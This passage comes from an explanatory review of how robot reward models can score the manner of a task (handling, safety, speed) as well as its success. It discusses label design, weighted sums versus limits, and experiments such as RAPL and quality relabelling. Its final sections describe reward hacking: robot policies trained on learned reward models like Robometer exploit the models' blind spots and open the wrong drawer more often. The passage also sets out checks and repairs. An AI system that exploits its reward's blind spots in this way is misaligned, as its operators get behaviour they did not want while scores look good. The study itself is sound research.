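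- They paired two attempts at the same task that differed in outcome or progress, such as an expert demonstration and a failure, and labelled the more successful one as better.
- They paired videos of different tasks and labelled the one that matched the instruction as better.
- They took one successful video, played part of it backwards, and labelled the forward version as better.

They describe the first kind of pair as teaching the model to distinguish execution quality, but the label depends entirely on how far each attempt got. Two complete successes both have a progress value of 1, so they never form such a pair. This data might rank a steady attempt at carrying a cup above a careless one if the careless one failed, but it includes no preference between them if both cups reached the plate.

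Their video preparation also removes information about speed. They reduce each video to eight frames so that the model can't use length as a sign of quality. This makes sense when the aim is to recognize completion, since failures often run until time is up. But eight frames from a twenty-second carry are almost three seconds apart, and a fast and a slow carry along the same path give the model nearly identical inputs.

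The grades that Lee and colleagues use to train their model exclude manner more explicitly. Each grade, from 1 to 5, describes the final state. A 5 means the final state satisfies all the requirements, and a 4 means it misses one minor requirement. They give every demonstration from a large robot collection a 5, since all of them succeeded, and make lower-scoring examples by changing the instruction or cutting the video short. A model that learned this scale perfectly would provide a terminal reward in the strict sense, even though it takes the whole video as input.

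RoboArena is a partial exception. Its evaluators judge which run was better and can consider more than completion. According to Tian and colleagues, the written reasons mention things like a stable grasp, safety-relevant contact, and shortcuts. So evaluators could take manner into account, although they weren't asked about it separately. When one run fails and the other succeeds, most people will choose the success however it was done, so manner should mainly affect the choice between runs with similar outcomes.

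Much of that information is lost when others reuse the data. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues treat the 0-to-100 scores as measures of progress, and Lee and colleagues convert them to their five grades. Tian and colleagues use the scores to rank runs, but they also use the written reasons when they describe failures to the GPT-5 evaluator. Someone studying preferences about how a task is done could return to the original data and read why the evaluator preferred one run when both scored 100.

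It is possible to label manner directly. Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Imagined Futures*, trained a reward model on five separate scores from a simulator: progress (P), whether the robot pursued the right goal (G), quality of handling (M), stability of the movement (E) and a rough measure of safety (S). They combine them as

(0.35P + 0.30G + 0.20M + 0.15E) × (0.35 + 0.65S)

An attempt with full marks on everything scores 1. One with full marks for progress and goal but 0.5 for handling, stability and safety scores 0.825 × 0.675, or about 0.56. If the safety score is low, a cap keeps the total below 0.34, however high the other scores are. The designers chose these weights, just as the designers of the safety benchmarks chose their limits, but the weights at least specify how much the way a task is done counts toward the score.

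The model judges clips of at most 0.4 seconds, which are long enough to show a jolt but too short to show the order of steps. It receives the robot's planned actions and a generated video predicting what they will look like. It sorted clips into low, medium and high on each of the five qualities with an accuracy between 0.73 and 0.76, where 1 is perfect. It was about as accurate on safety and handling as on the other qualities, so a model can learn something about them if it has labels for them.

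Choosing the best of five clips by the combined score was harder. The model was right 30 per cent of the time with only the opening image, 33 per cent with the predicted video, and 51 per cent with a recording of what actually happened. Part of that gain may come from clearer evidence of progress, which the combined score includes. When Kong and colleagues shuffled the labels for handling, safety and stability, accuracy with the predicted video fell from 33 to 29 per cent, so those labels contributed. But the simulator had computed them from recorded contacts, states and actions, which ordinary video lacks.

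## Training experiments that reward manner as well as success

A reward model trained on the right labels can score handling and safety, but a robot can't learn from those scores until someone decides how much weight to give them relative to success. A robot that learns to be gentler may also fail more often, so the designer has to decide how many more failures to accept in exchange for gentler handling.

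### A price or a limit

One option is a weighted sum, which puts a price on bad manner. In its simplest form, training looks for the policy with the highest value of

P(success) − λ · P(violation)

where a violation is a breach of some rule about manner, such as tilting a full cup too far, and λ is the weight of one violation, measured in successes. Suppose a careful policy succeeds in 80 per cent of its attempts and never breaks the rule, while a hasty one succeeds in 95 per cent and breaks it in 40 per cent. The careful policy scores 0.80 and the hasty one 0.95 − 0.40λ, so the sum favours care only if

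λ > (0.95 − 0.80) / 0.40 = 0.375

A designer who considers a violation a fifth as bad as a failure should therefore prefer the hasty robot, which scores 0.87. The same division can be applied to real results. When Fan and colleagues trained a policy on pairs of safe and unsafe successes, success fell by 0.8 points and violations fell by 5.8, so the change was worthwhile if a violation is more than about 0.14 (0.8/5.8) times as bad as a failure.

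The break-even weight also depends on how well the reward detects violations. If it misses half of them, it detects violations in only 20 per cent of the hasty policy's attempts, and λ has to exceed 0.75 before training favours the careful policy. A designer who thought carefully about spills and chose 0.5 would still get the hasty policy.

The alternative is to set a limit:

maximize P(success), subject to P(violation) ≤ d

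With d at 10 per cent, the hasty policy breaks the rule too often. A robot can succeed slightly more often than under the careful policy by acting hastily in a quarter of its attempts and carefully in the rest. It then breaks the rule in exactly 10 per cent of them and succeeds in 83.75 per cent. No value of λ singles out this mixture. Below 0.375 the hasty policy gives the highest sum, above it the careful one does, and at exactly 0.375 all mixtures tie.

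A limit therefore suits the laptop owner who accepts a spill on one carry in a hundred, because no score for single attempts can express that requirement. But a limit of 10 per cent gives no credit for reducing violations from 10 per cent to 1, while it would justify losing a great deal of success to reduce them from 11 per cent to 10. And if the detector misses half of the violations, a limit of 10 per cent actually permits 20.

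### Copying how people and objects move

Both forms need a measure of manner, and an early way to get one was to record people moving. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, worked on simulated characters for animation. They used a weighted sum:

reward = w_G · r_G + w_S · r_S

The task reward r_G depends on what the character achieves, such as reaching a target, and the style reward r_S depends on how it moves. The style reward works much like the second network in *Rank2Reward*, and is higher for movements that could pass as recorded human motion. The style network and the character's policy train against each other, which is why the method's full name is adversarial motion priors.

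Earlier methods made the character track particular clips. According to *AMP*, these methods often relied on carefully designed objectives, and they needed extra mechanisms to choose the right clip from large and varied collections. With the learned style reward, nobody has to sort the recordings, and the same style network can serve several tasks. The characters crossed an obstacle course using various kinds of locomotion and walked up to a target and punched it.

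A reward for resemblance can't separate what people like about a movement from what happens to be common in the recordings. If every actor favoured the left leg, the character would learn to do so too. An animator may want that, but a robot arm has no reason to move its elbow like a person's, and a robot with wheels can't copy a human gait. The demonstrations also don't show how much the style reduces success at the task. A character that punches the target in a lifelike way might have hit it more often if it had been free to move oddly. The weights on success and resemblance determine how much success the designer gives up.

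Verghese and Atkeson's reward checks whether points on an object move in the direction learned from human video. It follows the object and ignores the hand, which avoids the difference between human and robot bodies. For a task such as opening a microwave, they took clips of people doing it from two large video collections and tracked points on the door and in the background. They subtracted the background's motion to cancel most of the movement of the head-mounted camera. The robot started with a policy trained on 10 demonstrations and had 100 attempts, or roughly an hour to an hour and a half, to improve it. Verghese and Atkeson compared their reward with VIP, which uses the distance to a goal image.

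| Task | Success before | After training on point motion | After training on VIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a microwave | 45 per cent | 76.7 per cent | 23.3 per cent |
| Folding a cloth | 45 per cent | 73.3 per cent | 8.3 per cent |
| Wiping a counter | 40 per cent | 56.7 per cent | 21.7 per cent |

Each figure from training is the average of three runs, which varied a lot for the microwave. Still, VIP made the robot worse at all three tasks. In one run on the cloth, the robot moved its gripper straight to its position in the goal image and stopped there, without picking up the first corner.

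These are success rates, though, and nobody rated how the robot opened the door. A microwave door can only swing on its hinge, so the predicted direction carries almost no information about manner. A cup can move in any direction, and a network trained on people carrying cups might learn that they lift the cup before moving it sideways and don't let it tip. The robot would then learn those habits from the reward.

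The reward ignores speed, so it would not capture people's pace. Like a raw progress score, it may favour slow movement. A robot that takes 40 steps to open a door, moving it in the right direction throughout, earns twice as much reward before discounting as one that takes 20. The reward is half the full amount when a point moves 60 degrees away from its predicted direction and zero at 90 degrees or more, so movement in the wrong direction is never penalised. A robot that lets the door swing back and then opens it again keeps all the reward it earned the first time.

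The robot doesn't have to copy a person's grip or arm posture, but it could still learn to move the object in ways that only make sense for a human body, such as drawing a heavy pan towards the chest before turning with it.

### Rankings of robot videos

A more direct approach is to ask people which videos they prefer. *What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) did this with a method called RAPL, at first using a simulated person. The viewer ranks sets of three videos, and an image network like VIP's learns from the rankings which videos should count as similar. To compute the reward, RAPL uses optimal transport to match the robot's frames with those of a demonstration the viewer likes, making the total mismatch as small as possible. Each of the robot's frames loses reward in proportion to its mismatch.

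Suppose each video of the cup has three equally weighted frames. The robot's first and last frames match the preferred video exactly, but its middle frame shows the cup above the laptop instead of to one side. If the network measures that difference as 0.6, the attempt scores −0.2, while an attempt that went around the laptop scores 0. If the network does not detect laptops, the two attempts tie. This is why RAPL uses all the rankings to train the image network and none to train a separate scoring rule.

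The matching ignores the order of frames, and the network processes one frame at a time, so playing a video backwards wouldn't change its total reward. Carrying the cup at double speed throughout wouldn't change it either, because every position would still take up the same share of the video. RAPL can therefore learn where the cup should go and how upright it should be, but it can learn little about pace or the order of steps.

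For one of the simulated viewer's preferences, the true reward at each step was minus the distance between the object and its goal, with a further 2 points off if the object was too close to a forbidden zone. A reward based on progress gave high scores to videos in which the robot took the object through the zone. RAPL gave those videos low scores, and a policy trained with it succeeded about 80 per cent of the time, similar to one trained on the true reward.

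The number of rankings needed was modest. In a simulated task where a robot arm had to push two objects to a goal together, training with 150 rankings led to about 70 per cent success. Success was about 65 per cent with 100 rankings, 58 per cent with 50 and 45 per cent with 25. An ordinary reward model trained directly on the same 150 rankings reached no more than about 10 per cent.

"Success" in these experiments means finishing the task with a high true reward, so a robot that pushed the objects to the goal one at a time could fail. The figures therefore can't show whether respecting the preference made the robot less likely to finish. In a separate check without the grouping preference, RAPL reached about the same success rate as a progress reward trained on 500 demonstrations, so it can learn plain progress too.

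There is some evidence that a reward learned with RAPL can work for a robot whose body differs from the one in the videos. When the rankings concerned one make of arm and the learner was another, the reward's rank correlation with the true reward fell from 0.59 to 0.47, but remained higher than the alternatives. In a toy world, a long stick trained with a reward learned from videos of a shorter stick succeeded about 80 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent for the shorter one, which often lost one of its objects. None of these videos showed people, however.

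Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, used a real robot arm and real preferences. The user wanted the robot to pick up a cup by its handle, without touching the inside and contaminating the water. The user also wanted it to hold a bag of chips by the edge to avoid crushing them, and to pick up a fork by the handle and place it gently in a bowl. A final image might not show that the gripper had been in the water, or that the chips inside a closed bag were crushed.

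They first trained a policy on 100 demonstrations of each task that included both good and bad habits. The user ranked 20 sets of videos of the policy, and they learned a reward from those rankings and used it to produce 200 more without the user's help. They then trained the policy on these new rankings with direct preference optimization, the same method as in the experiment with safe and unsafe successes. The user judged the robot's behaviour as good or bad in 15 new arrangements of each task.

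| Share judged good | Before | RAPL, 20 rankings | Ordinary reward model, 60 rankings | 100 rankings made by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Fork | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Bag of chips | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

With 15 attempts, a difference of 0.1 is only one or two attempts. The improvement for the cup is too large to be luck, but 15 attempts are too few to show that 20 rankings work as well as 100, and for the fork 20 look worse. Using fewer rankings still saves worthwhile labour, since Tian and colleagues report that collecting 200 for one task takes about a day.

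These scores mix manner with failure at the task, since the untrained robot sometimes dropped the fork outside the bowl. They therefore don't show whether rewarding manner reduced success either. The approach looks better than imitation at avoiding human habits that don't suit a robot, because the user judged the robot's own attempts. People may still apply human standards to a robot, for example by wanting it to use a handle designed for fingers. But this user wanted the robot to use the handle to keep the water clean, and that reason applies to a gripper too.

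### Labels for the quality of a success

Rankings don't specify what was wrong with the worse video. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Success*, used explicit criteria instead. They took 327 successful demonstrations of eight simulated tasks, and raters checked whether the steps followed the intended sequence, whether the object ended in the right position and at the right angle, and whether the robot avoided unintended contact. Only 148 of the demonstrations earned a reward for elegance, given over 25 frames around the most important moment. (The checks on position and angle concern the final state, so part of what they call elegance is a stricter goal condition.)

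They used these labels to train a critic, a network that estimates how much reward will follow if the robot takes an action in a given situation. The training keeps these estimates cautious for actions that aren't in the demonstrations. They left the robot's policy unchanged. While the robot works, the critic scores each action the policy proposes, and software compares that score with the average of the last few scores, including the new one. If the two differ by more than a threshold, the robot samples several alternative actions from its policy and takes the one with the highest score.

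For example, if the last three scores were 0.70, 0.72 and 0.71 and the next is 0.35, the average of all four is 0.62, which is 0.27 above the latest score. With a threshold of 0.1, the robot would consider alternatives. This takes less computation than checking alternatives at every step, but it responds only to change. If a robot carries a cup at a constant bad angle and the score stays at 0.35, the average is also 0.35, so the robot continues without considering alternatives.

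Mao and colleagues report substantially better execution in simulation and on real tasks, including tasks that the critic hadn't seen in training. The critic can only choose among actions that the existing policy offers, which should limit both how much it can lower the success rate and how much it can improve the robot's manner. The demonstrations came from people, so they include hesitant corrections and objects released too early, which the labels are meant to steer the robot away from.

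A policy can also learn from quality labels directly. Kang, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling*, described a loop in which the labels come from formulas, such as the average tilt of a tray, rather than from raters:

1. Measure the quality of every successful demonstration and sort the demonstrations into four equal groups, from worst to best.
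2. Train a policy to imitate all of them, with the group number as an extra input.
3. Ask the policy for the best group, run it, and keep only the successful attempts.
4. Label each of these by the quality it actually achieved, whatever the robot was asked for.
5. Sort everything into four groups again, train a new policy and repeat.

As better attempts accumulate, the top group comes to represent higher quality than any of the original demonstrations had. The loop never has to weigh success against quality, because it sorts only successful attempts by quality. Poor successes are still useful because they teach the policy how to finish the task.

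A real robot arm had to carry a tray of wine glasses from one table to another without dropping any. People operating the robot by remote control succeeded in only 50 of 382 attempts. Compared with ordinary imitation, the method reduced the average tilt by 27 per cent, from about 3.8 to 2.8 degrees, and raised the success rate from 30.7 to 42.0 per cent. If each success rate comes from 150 attempts, as the design implies, the true gain in success could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 22 percentage points.

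Rewarding manner didn't reduce success here, but this was a favourable case, because glasses fall when the tray tilts. The second real task was similar, because the robot had to grasp cans from a moving conveyor belt and a faster arm reached more of them. Speed rose by 37 per cent, and throughput rose from 8.2 to 13.0 cans a minute. These results show that a robot can improve both manner and success when manner helps it succeed, but neither task tested what happens when care gets in the way, such as when the safe route around a laptop is longer.

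The simulated tasks are more mixed. Both quality and success improved over the rounds, but on several tasks a rival method ended with more successes of lower quality:

| Task and quality sought | Relabelling | Rival with the highest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Packing a box quickly | 45.8 per cent, 4.82 seconds | 60.7 per cent, 6.35 seconds |
| Picking up a book with little joint movement | 37.9 per cent, 4.63 radians | 47.0 per cent, 6.40 radians |
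| The "Square" task, done smoothly | 79.7 per cent, jerk of 8.5 | 83.0 per cent, jerk of 12.8 |

Which column is better depends on how much a failure matters, so there is still a trade-off between speed and success. The same trade-off appeared when attempts were sorted into more than four groups, which made the top group more select. The robot became slightly faster but less and less successful. Training only on the best successes did even worse on the conveyor, where throughput fell to 6.3 cans a minute, probably because it discarded so many examples of how to grasp a can.

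Two of the rival methods used the weighted sum, adding a quality reward to the task reward. On the book task, they succeeded in 0 and 4.3 per cent of attempts, and the few successes took 29.2 radians of joint movement, over six times as much as with relabelling. Training failed in these cases, rather than trading success for less movement. Kang and colleagues suggest that these training methods suit a success signal and make poor use of a reward for something else. If so, even a perfectly chosen λ may not produce the intended behaviour.

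Relabelling was also the best method for training the robot to depart from human habits. The arm at the conveyor moved at 258 millimetres a second, while the people who had demonstrated the task by remote control averaged 174. A formula ranked the attempts, so nothing in training rewarded the robot for matching its operators' pace. But a formula only covers what its designer thought of. Nobody asked whether people would like an arm that moves about 50% faster than its operators, and people who walked past the fast robot in the corridor found it less comfortable at first.

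### What optimization does to a reward's blind spots

Most of these methods rely on a learned model, and training can exploit that model's mistakes even when its scores look accurate. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of several, with the upper drawer already slightly open. The reward came from Robometer, the model trained on over a million trajectories, which was kept frozen during training. In a wrong-object failure, the robot pulls the upper drawer further open and leaves the middle one shut.

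| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B, another learned model | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| The simulator's own measure of completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2 per cent of its attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 per cent. Judged only by success rate, Robometer would have seemed to be working. On a real arm, success rose from 10.8 to 17.5 per cent with the policies trained with Robometer, but they opened the wrong drawer in 24.2 per cent of 120 attempts, up from 8.3 per cent.

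Robometer also passes the usual test of a reward model. Given a random success and a random failure from the untrained robot's attempts, it scores the success higher 85 per cent of the time. But in most failures the robot hardly achieves anything, which makes them easy to recognize. When a success is paired with a wrong-object failure, Robometer scores the success higher only 54 per cent of the time.

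The explanation uses a standard result about training that penalizes a policy for straying from where it started. The ideal outcome of such training multiplies the probability of each attempt by e^(r/β), where r is its reward and β the strength of the penalty, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the drawer task, successes scored 0.64 on average and wrong-object failures 0.61. The average over all attempts was 0.32, so the remaining failures must have scored about 0.18. Suppose β is 0.5 and every attempt gets the average score for its kind:

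| Kind of attempt | Share before | e^(r/β) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17 per cent | 3.60 | 30 per cent |
| Wrong-object failure | 14 per cent | 3.39 | 23 per cent |
| Other failure | 69 per cent | 1.43 | 47 per cent |

The reward ranks successes slightly higher, but the first two kinds both grow because they score far above the failures they replace. Their measured shares after training were about 27 and 25 per cent, which is close to the predictions for such a crude calculation.

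The same arithmetic applies to unsafe successes as to wrong-object failures, which are failures of outcome. If a reward model scores a hasty carry about as well as a careful one, training will turn failures into both hasty and careful carries. In a small example from the drawer experiment, some attempts opened the correct drawer but also pulled the upper one well out. Their share, calculated by subtracting the failures from all attempts that disturbed the upper drawer, rose by about 4.8 points with Robometer and 3.4 with the simulator's measure.

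Adding another learned term, for manner, could make this problem worse. Suppose a smoothness score, with a weight of 0.3, gives 0.9 to a robot that confidently opens the wrong drawer and 0.4 to one that fumbles. The wrong-object failure's reward lead over other failures then grows from 0.43 to 0.58, so training favours it more strongly. A new term helps only if it gives low scores to the behaviour that the first term misses. Luo and colleagues found that a classifier trained on the simulator's labels scored wrong-object failures below average, and that training on it raised success without increasing those failures.

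They also propose a check before training, which involves running the initial policy a few hundred times, labelling the attempts, and comparing the average reward of the unwanted kind with that of the attempts it competes with. On the drawer task, those are all the other attempts. In a second task, cube stacking, the robot mostly chose between two cubes, so they compared stacks of the wrong cube with stacks of the right one. The check correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would increase in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training. In the stacking arrangement that the check flagged, wrong-object failures rose from 20 to 69 per cent.

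A designer could use the same check for manner by comparing unsafe successes with safe ones, if someone can tell which are which. A person watching a video can see which drawer opened, but few people could tell by eye that a contact reached 250 newtons.

Luo and colleagues tried a repair that fixed one fault but could hide another. After each attempt, they copied the simulator's final state, put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its original place, rendered new images, and scored those with Robometer. Opening the upper drawer no longer earned a reward. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as with the simulator's own measure. But if a robot knocked over a glass on its way to the drawer, the new images would show the glass standing. They also tried leaving the objects where they were and instead cancelling the reward if an unnamed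 object moved, but training then failed on the drawers because even successful attempts nudge the neighbouring ones.
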